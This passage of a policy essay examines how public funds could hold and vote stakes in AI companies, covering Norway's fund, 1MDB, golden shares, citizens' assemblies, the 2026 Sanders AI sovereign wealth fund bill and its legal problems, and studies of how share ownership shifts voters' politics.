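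Since 2021 the fund has published its votes five days before each meeting, so other investors can follow its lead and journalists can check whether it does what it says. Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, reviewed its votes on nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies since 2013. The fund backed 89.8 per cent of the boards' proposals and opposed 54.6 per cent of those from shareholders, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026). It opposed requests for information about the risks of AI and the effects of social media on children, even where the requests seemed to match what the fund says it expects of companies.

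The fund's head of governance, Carine Smith Ihenacho, replied that boards know their companies best and that shareholder proposals can be too detailed. The fund prefers to talk to companies, and in 2025 it held 3,198 meetings with 1,341 of them. Digi.no's *Å ikke velge er også et valg*, a Norwegian commentary, objects that this moves influence from the fairly open shareholder meeting into private conversations. It adds that a fund that owns about 1 per cent of the big technology companies makes a political choice even when it does nothing.

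Talking to companies may have some effect. Of 59 companies that the fund had asked to adopt climate targets, 17 per cent had set targets that met a recognized scientific standard, a larger proportion than among similar companies it hadn't asked. But the fund assessed the results itself, and it may have picked companies that were more likely to agree. It has also become less willing to back other shareholders' sustainability proposals. It supported 73 in 2025, down from 160 the year before, according to IPE. There were fewer to vote on, but its rate of support also fell, from 34 to 23 per cent. The fund said the quality of the proposals had declined.

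When the fund does oppose a company, it often loses. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion. It objected to the size of the award, the dilution of other shareholders, and Tesla's dependence on one person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s $1 Trillion Musk Award Opposed by Norway Wealth Fund* (2025). The fund was Tesla's ninth-largest shareholder, with a 1.14 per cent stake worth about $11.6 billion, according to RTTNews' *Norway's $2 Tln Wealth Fund Opposes Elon Musk's $1 Tln Tesla Pay* (2025).

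Musk's pay package passed with more than 75 per cent of the vote, DW reports. Musk voted his own stake of about 15 per cent, but the package would have passed without it, because roughly 70 per cent of the other votes were in favour. If every shareholder had voted, 22 holders as large as the Norwegian fund would have had to change sides to defeat it. The fund had also opposed Musk's pay in 2018 and 2024 and lost both times. A shareholder with nine shares came closer to stopping the 2018 award by going to court. In November 2026 the fund said it would vote against the newer package again at Tesla's meeting on 3 December, where the vote is mostly non-binding.

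Nolan (2026) reports in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that the fund backed investors who wanted Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 52 per cent of the votes, so they can defeat any such proposal.

### 1MDB: how the controls failed

In 2009 Malaysia's finance ministry took over a state investment company and renamed it 1Malaysia Development Berhad, or 1MDB. Its official purpose was national development. Its controls failed one after another, and American prosecutors later estimated that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it.

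1. **Appointments.** The prime minister, Najib Razak, was also finance minister, so he ran the ministry that owned 1MDB. He chaired its board of advisers too, and the company's rules required his written consent to appoint or remove directors and to make large investments. Nobody inside the company could overrule him.
2. **The mandate.** "Development" could cover almost any deal, so outsiders had no simple test of whether an investment was proper. 1MDB also raised most of its money by borrowing, which meant that parliament didn't have to vote for the money in a budget.
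3. **Payments.** In 2009, 1MDB agreed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with an oil company called PetroSaudi. It sent $700 million of this to a company that belonged to Jho Low, a businessman with no official post at 1MDB. The directors found out and asked for the money back, but they didn't get it, and the chairman resigned.
4. **Publication.** 1MDB changed its auditors twice after they asked awkward questions, and it published its accounts late. The government later classified the auditor general's report on the company as an official secret.
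5. **Investigation.** In July 2015, with an official inquiry under way, Najib replaced the attorney general and dismissed his deputy prime minister, who had criticized the handling of 1MDB. The new attorney general cleared him.

About $681 million reached Najib's personal bank accounts shortly before the 2013 election, which his coalition won with a minority of the votes. He said the money was a gift from the Saudi royal family. Journalists, foreign prosecutors and finally the voters, who removed him in 2018, held him to account after the controls inside Malaysia's government had failed to. Malaysian courts later convicted him of abuse of power and money laundering.

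Prime ministers have also chaired Khazanah, Malaysia's older state investment fund, without a comparable scandal, so a prime minister's involvement doesn't always lead to theft. 1MDB's thieves used private deals whose value outsiders couldn't check. A fund that held Alphabet shares at an independent bank would be much harder to rob this way. A stake in OpenAI would have less of this protection because no public market sets its price.

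Safe storage doesn't protect the votes, however. A government could leave every share where it was and still tell the managers how to vote.

### Golden shares

Norway couldn't stop a pay award with $11.6 billion of Tesla stock. The US government has stopped a factory closure with one share.

President Trump made a golden share a condition of approving the Japanese company Nippon Steel's $14.1 billion purchase of U.S. Steel. The share lets him appoint a director and veto certain decisions, according to Spotlight PA (2025). U.S. Steel needs consent to cut base salaries before the end of 2030, delay $10.8 billion of planned investment, or buy an American competitor, Newsio (2025) reported. The share also protects the Granite City plant in Illinois through 2027. When the company planned to shut down that plant in September 2025, Trump used the golden share to stop it, according to Paoli (2025).

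An elected politician prevented a company from closing a plant, which is close to what many people want from public ownership. The case also fits the bargaining example in which citizens with a veto and no income claim got 50 of the 100. The government could use its veto because U.S. Steel's buyer needed its approval. Intel's shareholders, by contrast, gave up about 10 per cent of their company to a government that promised to vote with the board.

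But U.S. Steel's charter gives the veto power to Trump personally, or to someone he chooses, for as long as he is president, and to federal agencies only afterwards, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump wrote that he held the share, gave its powers to a Commerce Department official and appointed a lawyer from the same department as director. Both work for him, and he can replace them. David McCall, the president of the steelworkers' union, complained that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

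China's government holds similar small stakes, called special management shares, in technology companies. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times (2023). In April 2021 a state fund bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and could then nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. The official it chose has a say in strategy, acquisitions and the use of profits, and some control over content, according to AsiaFundManagers. In January 2023 a related fund bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over a video service and a web browser.

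Two directors can outvote one, so the board seat alone doesn't explain the government's influence. Such stakes also carry vetoes over important decisions, as the legal scholar Angela Zhang explains in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*. And the companies had recently seen regulators block the stock market listing of Ant, the financial company set up by Alibaba's co-founder, and bar the ride-hailing company DiDi from taking new customers. The government would have had a great deal of leverage over ByteDance without owning any of it, so it is hard to tell how much the 1 per cent stake added.

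A golden share only lets its holder block decisions, but the holder can demand something in return for its consent. For example, a government with a veto over where an AI company builds its data centres could approve a site in return for a concession unrelated to data centres.

### A government that wants a favour

Suppose a government is two months from an election and behind in the polls. Thirty million voters ask one company's AI assistant about politics, and the government wants the assistant to give more favorable answers about its record.

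Suppose a company has no controlling founder and a public fund holds 20 of its 100 votes. Of the other 80, 35 would support the present directors, 25 would oppose them and 20 wouldn't be cast. The directors win by 55 to 25 if the fund supports them and lose by 45 to 35 if it opposes them. Whoever controls the fund's votes can therefore threaten the directors with dismissal.

#### A fund that the treasury runs

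Suppose the finance minister phones the company's chair and hints that the fund may vote against the directors at the next board election. If the directors believe the threat, they change the company's AI assistant as the minister wants, and the fund votes for them as usual. Requiring the fund to publish its votes wouldn't expose this, because the voting record would look normal. Ministers would also have to publish their contacts with companies, and someone would have to catch those who didn't.

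The case for this design is that voters can remove a minister but not Mark Zuckerberg. It would also let an elected government act quickly if a company tilted its assistant towards the opposition. But the design is weakest when the assistant is tilted towards the government, which is when people most need protection. Voters would have to punish the minister in the same election that the tilt was meant to influence, after getting some of their information from the assistant.

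In *AI*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects government board members to use AI companies for political purposes, and companies to use their government connection to get rules that keep out new competitors. A company that had done the government a favour before an election would be well placed to ask for such a rule afterwards.

#### A fund at arm's length

In Norway, the minister can't tell the fund's managers how to vote its shares. Company directors know this, so a call from the minister doesn't frighten them. The minister could ask parliament to change the rules or wait until the managers' terms end, but either would take time and attract attention.

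The government could still offer the company money. Suppose it proposes a contract that would add $5 billion to the company's value, on the understanding that the company's AI assistant becomes friendlier to the government. The fund owns 20 per cent of the company and would gain $1 billion. Fund managers who must seek the highest return have a reason to support directors who accept, unless they expect a scandal to cost the fund more. They might never learn about the understanding.

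The main problem with an arm's-length fund is that it protects the citizens' money from the government without giving citizens any influence over what the companies do. Parliament could require the managers to vote against directors who interfere in elections. But then unelected officials with a fifth of the votes at a company that shapes what people read would have to decide what counts as interference. Mímir Kristjánsson, a left-wing member of Norway's parliament, argues that every vote the fund casts is political, whatever its managers say. He is probably right about AI companies, but a government that acted on his view could end up running the fund itself.

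#### Individual accounts and a citizens' body

Each adult could have an account with an equal stake in the fund, while a randomly selected group of citizens decides how to vote all the shares. The accounts would make it harder for a government to punish people by stopping their payments, since it would have to take property from named owners. The group would vote on the owners' behalf because almost nobody has a reason to study the ballots on their own.

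Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, propose such a body for index funds. They would draw 150 investors at random each year and pay them to meet for two weekends. The investors would choose which issues to discuss on the first weekend, then hear from experts and write guidelines for the fund's votes on the second. The estimated cost is $1.1 million, which for Vanguard's S&P 500 funds would come to about 92 cents for every $1 million invested. People with more money invested would be more likely to be drawn, though a public fund could give everyone the same chance.

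Two calculations help to show how well 150 people can stand in for a population. If a fraction x of the population belongs to some group, the chance that at least one member of the group is drawn is

1 − (1 − x)^150

A group that makes up 2 per cent of the population has about a 95 per cent chance of having at least one member drawn. But by chance, a position that 49 per cent of people support would win a simple majority in more than a third of such assemblies. Hart and colleagues recommend requiring 60 per cent of the members, because the position would then win in fewer than one in 100.

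The government in the example would have to win over at least 90 people whose names are secret. They will soon return to their ordinary lives, so they don't need ministers' help to be re-elected or promoted. If 49 per cent of the country would welcome a friendlier assistant, the assembly would almost certainly refuse to threaten the directors.

The 60 per cent rule makes it just as hard to punish directors who have already given in. Suppose the news comes out after the election and 55 per cent of citizens want those directors removed. The chance that at least 90 of the 150 members agree is only about one in eight. If they don't, and the fund abstains, the directors keep their seats by 35 votes to 25. A lower threshold would make the body more useful against bad directors, but also easier for a government with the support of a large minority to exploit.

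Whoever organizes the assembly may also be able to steer it, since they draw the names, recruit replacements for people who refuse, and write the briefing papers. Hart and colleagues would let members choose their own experts and agenda, but call self-selection the weakest point of such assemblies because the people who agree to come may be unusually interested in the subject. Members might also ask an AI assistant to summarize the papers, possibly the same assistant they are voting about.

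A citizens' body of this kind has never directed a fund's votes on a large scale. A Dutch pension fund convened 55 members, who met for three days and approved 49 proposals on responsible investment, but only as advice to the board. In 2025 seven Norwegian nonprofits brought together 56 people to discuss the oil fund, which now pays for about a fifth of the government's budget. They sent parliament 19 recommendations on how to use the money, which it was free to ignore. Neither group had enough power to give a government or company much reason to influence it. Hart and colleagues also propose starting with an advisory body, which the fund could overrule if it explained why.

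### Power over companies and power over citizens

Anyone who captured a public fund strong enough to make AI companies listen could use those companies against the public. A government that controlled 20 per cent of the votes at every large AI company could influence what assistants say about it, which journalists and campaigners lose access, and what the companies tell the police about their users.

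Competition normally gives people some protection, because they can switch from a biased assistant to a rival's. The American Action Forum points out that government directors on the boards of competing companies would all represent the same owner. American law forbids one person from serving on the boards of two competitors, but different officials who answer to the same president could have much the same effect.

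Parliament could divide the public's stake among four separate funds with different managers, each holding 5 of the company's 100 votes. If a government captured one fund, the directors would still win 50 to 30. It would have to capture all four to win, because capturing three would tie the vote at 40 each. But the division would also protect directors who deserved to be removed, because all four funds would have to agree to remove them.

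Norway's fund invests only abroad and owns so little of each company that a government that captured it couldn't do much harm through its votes. A US fund could own half of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products American voters use every day, and Norway's good record is very weak evidence that such a fund would be safe.

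## A test case: the US bill for a 50 per cent public stake

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give a federal fund half the shares and half the votes in every large American AI company. This goes far beyond the 5 per cent stakes that companies have offered. The bill is detailed enough to show what the public could do with those votes and who would control them in practice.

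### Which companies would pay, and how

The levy would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robots, or large AI models. A model counts as large if its developer used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, the level at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia would have to pay, as would, probably, many makers of industrial robots.

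Sanders chose to tax shares because, as he told the Senate in a speech printed in the Congressional Record, they are "far more valuable" than profits. Unlike the windfall clause and Meidner's plan for Sweden, a tax on shares can collect from a company that makes a loss.

Companies would give the fund new shares of every class they have. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 more, so that the fund owned 100 of 200. The company would spend no cash, but each existing share would represent half as much of the company as before. A company that handed over too few shares would owe enough additional shares to bring the fund's stake up to 60 per cent.

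The company would also have to give the fund one share for every new share it issued to an investor or employee. If a company worth $1 trillion after the levy, split equally between the fund and private owners, raised $10 billion from new investors, the fund's holding would rise from $500 billion to $505 billion and the earlier private owners' holding would fall to $495 billion. The rule would keep new shares from diluting the public's half, but it would make issuing them an expensive way to raise money, so AI companies would probably borrow more. Buying shares back would reduce the private owners' influence. If the fund and the private owners each held 100 shares and the company bought back 20 from the private owners, the fund would own 100 of the remaining 180, or 56 per cent.

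The levy would also fall all at once. The owners of a start-up worth $4 billion with AI sales of $199 million would lose half the company if it sold another $2 million, so they might well choose to keep it from growing. A levy that rose gradually with sales would avoid this problem, but the public would not get a large block of votes at smaller companies.

### Splitting off the AI business

Sanders wants the public to own half of Amazon's AI business but not half of its warehouses, so the bill would give companies 90 days to separate their AI operations from everything else. AT&T took nearly two years to break up its telephone monopoly in the 1980s.

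After the split, the AI company couldn't run or finance any other kind of business, share directors or executives with one, or enter a joint venture with one. No entity engaged in another business could hold the AI company. Amazon and Alphabet would presumably have to give up their large stakes in Anthropic. The bill doesn't define "held", so the rule might apply to pension funds.

The split would also tempt founders who own shares in both companies to shift value out of the AI company. Suppose a founder owns 10 per cent of a search company and 10 per cent of the AI company that used to be part of it. The levy cuts his stake in the AI company to 5 per cent. If the AI company then sells its services to the search company for $1 billion less than they are worth, he loses $50 million on one stake and gains $100 million on the other. This practice, known as tunnelling, ruined many Czech companies,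 and the fund would need its own directors in the AI company to stop it.

### What half the votes could do

For example, a company with 90 ordinary shares carrying one vote each and 10 founder's shares carrying ten votes each would have to issue 90 more ordinary shares and 10 more founder's shares.

| Owner | Shares after the levy | Votes before | Votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10 with ten votes | 100 of 190 (52.6 per cent) | 100 of 380 (26.3 per cent) |
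| Other private owners | 90 with one vote | 90 of 190 (47.4 per cent) | 90 of 380 (23.7 per cent) |
| Public fund | 10 with ten votes and 90 with one | None | 190 of 380 (50 per cent) |

Because the company has to pay in every class, it can't satisfy the levy with non-voting shares. The founder also loses his majority.

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block anything that needs a majority shareholder vote, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but it couldn't pass anything alone. Shareholders don't vote on most business decisions. To "block decisions that hurt the American people", as the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) promises, the fund would need control of the board.

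In a contested election, the vote would be tied only if every private owner voted against the fund, and the sitting directors would then normally stay. But if the owners of 10 of the 90 ordinary shares did not vote, as many small shareholders don't, the fund would win by 190 votes to 180 and could fill every seat. The commission in charge of the fund would have to elect as many directors as its votes allowed, so in practice half the shares would probably give it the whole board.

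Based on voting figures from late 2024 to 2026, the levy would cut Larry Page and Sergey Brin's combined share of the votes in Alphabet's AI business from 52 to 26 per cent, and Mark Zuckerberg's share in Meta's from 61 to about 30 per cent, if the new companies kept their parents' share structures. At SpaceX, Elon Musk's share of the votes would fall from 85 to about 42 per cent. He would also lose control of the class of shares that elects most of the board, because his holding in it would fall from 94 to 47 per cent, against the fund's 50.

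The bill counts all stock as equity, so Anthropic would have to give the fund as many shares of the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special class of stock as the trust holds. The trust and the fund would then have to agree on the directors whom the trust now chooses alone. The founders' special share would also lose half its power. The public would gain a great deal of influence over Anthropic, but a president's appointees could block the choices of trustees responsible for safety.

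If the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors comes with a special class of stock, the foundation would have to share that right with the fund. If it rests on a contract, the levy wouldn't affect it, and the fund could own half of OpenAI without electing any directors. Other founders could try to secure control by contract in the 90 days before the levy took effect. Since 2024, Delaware law has allowed companies to give shareholders contractual vetoes over company decisions, and the bill doesn't cancel such contracts. Congress would have to close this gap if it wants the public's votes to count.

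### The commission and its five goals

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would run the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate all seven commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. The Senate majority leader would submit lists of candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House would submit them for three, so a party that controlled both chambers would write every list. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms and couldn't own stock in AI companies or work for one for five years afterwards.

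The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, in consultation with the Secretary of Labor. These goals often conflict, and the bill doesn't rank them. For example, an AI system that lets a company dismiss half its staff may be good for solvency and bad for workers. The commissioners could therefore justify almost any vote, much as the managers of Malaysia's 1MDB could call almost any deal "development". But commissioners who had to maximize returns, as the managers of Norway's fund do, could hardly ever vote against a profitable product.

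The fund's directors would also have to pursue the five goals, even when this hurt the company financially, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. This would remove a serious legal obstacle to using shares for anything except profit. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that the fund would fail because a business that acts against its financial interests can't expect to stay profitable. This is too strong, since a company can give up some profit and still make a lot of money. But private investors would pay less for shares in a company whose directors might sacrifice profit, and the fund's half would lose value too.

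The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and report once a year on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company. But the bill bars commissioners from sitting on those boards, so a literal reading would leave the people who held the seats out of the report. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily fix, but it matters because those directors would have more influence than anyone else at the fund.

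Finally, the commission couldn't use its votes in a way that coordinated competition between companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this rule when the fund's directors at every company have the same goals. Enforcing it might also stop the commission from doing what many supporters want most. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are both about to release a model that could help people make biological weapons. If the fund makes only one of them wait, the other takes its customers and the danger remains. If the fund makes both wait, it has arguably coordinated competitors. Congress could add an exception for public safety, but then the commission would decide what counted as safety.

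### Can the president dismiss the commissioners?

The bill would let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a protection with the same wording in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit his priorities, without claiming that they had neglected their work. Since 1935 the court had allowed Congress to protect such commissioners from dismissal. The justices overruled that precedent by six votes to three, reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be free to dismiss anyone who uses it for him.

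Members of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept their protection from removal in another case decided the same day. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two law professors who proposed a tax of this kind before Sanders did, write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that his commission is modelled on the Federal Reserve to shield it from political pressure. But the court based the Federal Reserve's exception on the long history of independent central banking, which a commission for AI shares doesn't have. Congress probably couldn't solve this by giving the shares to the Federal Reserve. The ruling bars Congress from giving it regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy, according to the law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026).

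Defenders of the bill could argue that the commission wouldn't have executive power. The FTC makes rules, judges cases and sues companies, whereas the commission would only own shares and vote them. The court accepted that some offices may carry no executive power and didn't define the term. But it held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The commission would impose Congress's five goals on private companies, through directors with a legal immunity that other shareholders' directors don't have. The protection against removal would therefore probably fail.

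If it did, the president could dismiss every commissioner who wouldn't vote as he wished. He would still need the Senate to confirm replacements from the congressional lists, but he could leave the seats empty. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of commissioners for a decision, so courts would have to settle whether two or three loyal ones could vote half the shares of every large AI company. This president would have 50 of a company's 100 votes, compared with the 20 that let the finance minister in the earlier example frighten directors.

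Congress can still set rules for how a commission makes decisions, and the Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority. If decisions needed five of the seven votes, the four members of the largest party would have to persuade at least one other member. A president who dismissed the other three could stop the fund from voting but couldn't direct its votes.

This would be much safer, but it would give control of the company back to its founder. In the example above, if the fund doesn't cast its 190 votes, the founder has 100 of the other 190, or 52.6 per cent, the same share as before the levy. A president friendly with the founder could bring this about just by firing three people.

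### Where $350 billion a year would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each person in the United States.

The bill authorizes Congress to spend up to 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, after costs, on direct payments and on things such as health care and housing. The payments aren't guaranteed, because Congress would have to vote for them and could instead spend all the money on hospitals or spend nothing.

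The fund would also need cash, but it would start with only shares. To provide the whole $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid roughly $630 billion in dividends in 2024, and Anthropic doesn't expect to pay any for now. The commission's directors could vote for dividends anyway, but a company worth $1.5 trillion would have to pay out $75 billion a year that it might otherwise spend on computers and research.

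The fund could sell shares instead. The bill says payments shall not "require" a sale, which doesn't seem to forbid one. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund could sell shares regularly without diluting its influence. But a fund with exactly half the votes could no longer block a majority after selling a single share. If it sold 5 per cent of its holdings every year, it would have 47.5 per cent of each company after one year and about 30 per cent after ten, not counting shares it received from new issues. It would also have to find buyers for $350 billion of stock a year, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its record listing.

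Congress could avoid both problems by borrowing the money or using other tax revenue. The public would then keep its votes, but the $1,030 wouldn't come from the AI companies. A smaller payment would be more realistic. If dividends came to 1 per cent of the companies' value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

Sanders's office says that if AI companies fall in value, the companies will bear the losses, not the federal government. The government wouldn't have paid for the shares, but if the companies lost half their value, the 5 per cent would fall from $1,030 a person to about $515, and anyone who had come to rely on the full amount would feel the loss.

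### Is the levy constitutional?

In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that the government would be confiscating property. The Fifth Amendment allows it to take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation. The Supreme Court has applied this even to a New York rule that made a landlord accept a cable box on the roof. Somin thinks that calling the seizure a tax makes no difference, since the government could otherwise "tax" a family by taking half its house. He adds that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, and that control is a large part of owning property.

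Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes don't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. They argue that shares, like shells, are ordinary articles of commerce. This precedent supports a tax paid in shares, but Maryland didn't take half of anyone's business, and the shells gave it no say in choosing the oyster packers' managers. Somin's argument seems stronger as long as the levy is 50 per cent and the shares carry votes. It would be harder to call a levy of 2 per cent a confiscation.

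If the courts agreed with Somin, the government would owe the owners about $7 trillion, roughly what it spends in a year. The fund would then be no better off than if it had bought the shares.

Congress must also divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, unless it is a tax on income. If this levy counted as direct, Wyoming's share would be about $12 billion, though Wyoming has hardly any AI companies to pay it. Sanders calls the levy an excise on AI activity because excises don't have to be divided by population, and the Supreme Court accepted a federal excise on doing business as a corporation in 1911. But a one-time charge of half a company's stock looks more like a tax on ownership than on activity. Glogower (2024) warns that judges could block a new federal tax by labelling it direct.

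Somin concedes that Trump's method, in which the government uses subsidies or regulatory pressure to get companies to hand over shares, is less obviously unconstitutional. But that method gave the government almost no influence over Intel.

### The argument over the bill

Sanders justifies the levy by saying that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should share the proceeds, as Alaskans do with oil. Somin replies that almost everything, including cars and refrigerators, also depends on earlier discoveries, and that writers whose work a company has stolen should sue for damages. Sanders's argument supports some payment to the public, but it doesn't explain why the public should get half, or why only Americans should be paid when the models were also trained on books by people in other countries.

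In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security a few days before the bill, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's worry about concentrated power but want a different remedy. They argue that public ownership would give the government a reason to help AI companies grow, and suspect that this is why some of the companies' owners like the idea. They would raise money with taxes, for example on data centres' energy use, and shape the industry by building public AI models to compete with private ones. Their example is the Swiss model Apertus, though they admit it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models.

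Their plan would be much easier to defend in court, and it wouldn't give a president a way to control half of every company's votes. But taxes give the public money without any say over the companies, and a public model gives people influence over a company like OpenAI only if it is good enough for customers to switch to.

The Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, compares the bill with a 1930s debate. The first Social Security law would have built up a large pension reserve, and some policymakers considered investing it in company shares. Business groups and some supporters of the New Deal feared that this would give Washington too much power over industry. Congress restricted the reserve to government bonds, and within four years it had largely abandoned the plan for a large reserve. Hoover regards Canada's public pension fund as a better model, because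 its directors are chosen for their expertise and the federal government can't change its rules without broad agreement from the provinces. A future American Congress could rewrite Sanders's rules with an ordinary law.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz worry more about what will happen without a law. They expect private deals between Trump and the companies to produce non-voting stakes that any later administration could cancel. They call such deals a form of corruption, in which companies trade equity for lighter regulation. They also think the industry should prefer a statute, since its rules would be public and the same for everyone. *Trump v. Slaughter* weakens this argument. If a president can dismiss the commissioners, companies would still have to please him, and he would control half their votes. Somin had already asked Sanders's supporters whether they wanted the AI industry under the control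 of "the likes of Trump".

Hoover cites recent polling in which most American workers supported some kind of public AI fund or dividend. But people who like the idea of a dividend may not support a 50 per cent levy, especially if their own pensions hold AI shares.

The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). Trump had said two weeks earlier that a government stake in AI firms could be "a partnership with the American public", but he and OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a voluntary scheme. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed the bill in committee in August, where it had been since the day Sanders introduced it. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

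Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the legislation he plans to revive in January is separate from the public stake bill and would permanently ban AI systems that surpass the human brain in most functions.

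## Whether shareholders will vote against their own income

Even with half the votes in every AI company, the public would have very little leverage if it always voted for higher profits. To have leverage, citizens or whoever votes on their behalf must sometimes be willing to lose money.

### A rule that costs $200 a year

Suppose each of 100 citizens receives $1,000 a year from AI companies, and a new safety rule would cut this by $200. A citizen who thinks only of themselves will vote for the rule if it prevents more than $200 a year of harm to them, so the vote depends on who would be harmed without the rule.

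| Harm the rule prevents each year | Total harm prevented | Total dividends lost | Votes for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 to each of the 100 citizens | $30,000 | $20,000 | 100 |
| $5,000 to each of 30 citizens | $150,000 | $20,000 | 30 |
| $250 to each of 60 citizens | $15,000 | $20,000 | 60 |

The rule that does the most good loses by 70 votes to 30, but the rule that protects 60 people passes even though it costs more than it saves.

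The 70 wouldn't have to be saints to change their minds. The rule that protects the other 30 would leave the average citizen $1,300 better off. Someone who gives a weight of w to the average citizen's result, and 1 − w to their own, will vote for it if

1,300 × w > 200 × (1 − w)

This is true once w is more than about 13 per cent.

Some rules protect lives instead of money. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. By that standard, a rule that costs each person $200 is worthwhile if it cuts everyone's yearly risk of dying by at least 1 in 65,000. That would prevent about 5,200 deaths a year in the United States, roughly an eighth of the number on the roads. But nobody can count the deaths that an unreleased AI model would cause, as they can with road deaths. The rule's supporters could therefore only guess at its benefit, while the companies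 could tell every voter exactly how much it would cost them.

Citizens may become less willing to accept such a rule as dividends replace wages. If AI took most people's jobs and dividends rose to $30,000, the same cut of a fifth would cost $6,000 a year, and the rule would have to prevent about 157,000 deaths a year to meet the same standard. If dividends rose to $300,000, people could lose a fifth and still live very well. A majority would probably be hardest to get in between, when people can live on their dividends but have little to spare.

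### What shares do to voters

No country has given all its citizens AI shares, so there is no direct evidence of how they would vote. But economists have studied how receiving other kinds of shares affected people's politics.

The best experiment took place in Israel before the election of March 2015. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to buy shares, worth $50 or $100, and gave the other 309 none. Each week participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision, which gave them a reason to follow the market. Jha and Shayo asked about politics in separate surveys. When they asked participants what researchers could learn from the study, only one mentioned the election.

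Of the voters chosen to receive shares, 30.9 per cent voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks with the Palestinians, compared with 24.8 per cent of the control group. Right-wing parties got 31.2 per cent of the vote in the first group and 35.8 per cent in the control group, though this difference is less certain. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

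The participants don't seem to have been voting to make money. Jha and Shayo cashed out about a third of them just before the election, and the effect on their votes was at least as strong as on those who still held shares. Owning shares seems to have made people think more about what the conflict cost the whole economy, and they became more willing to accept painful concessions for peace.

This is encouraging for anyone who hopes shareholders will look beyond their own dividends. But peace tends to raise share prices, and a rule that cuts dividends by a fifth would lower them. Jha and Shayo would expect a weaker effect if people received large stakes in companies that benefit from conflict. An AI company that a safety rule would hurt is much more like those companies. Participants' views on redistribution and government intervention also moved slightly to the right, if at all.

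In Finland, new shareholders moved to the right politically. Finns who wanted a landline used to buy a certificate in their local telephone company, which its customers owned together. In the late 1990s, three of these 17 companies became listed companies and gave their customers shares. Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila (2013), in *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior*, estimate that about 120,000 people became owners of listed shares for the first time. This did not make them richer on paper, because they had already owned part of the same company.

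The published version of *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* finds that the right-of-centre vote rose by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points in the affected areas. Self-interest doesn't explain this well, since a one-point tax cut would have brought each new shareholder only about 60 cents more a year. Kaustia and his colleagues think that owning shares may have led people to view politics as investors would. They compared areas, not individuals. The affected areas were more urban, but the result held when the researchers compared these areas with places that had similar voting histories.

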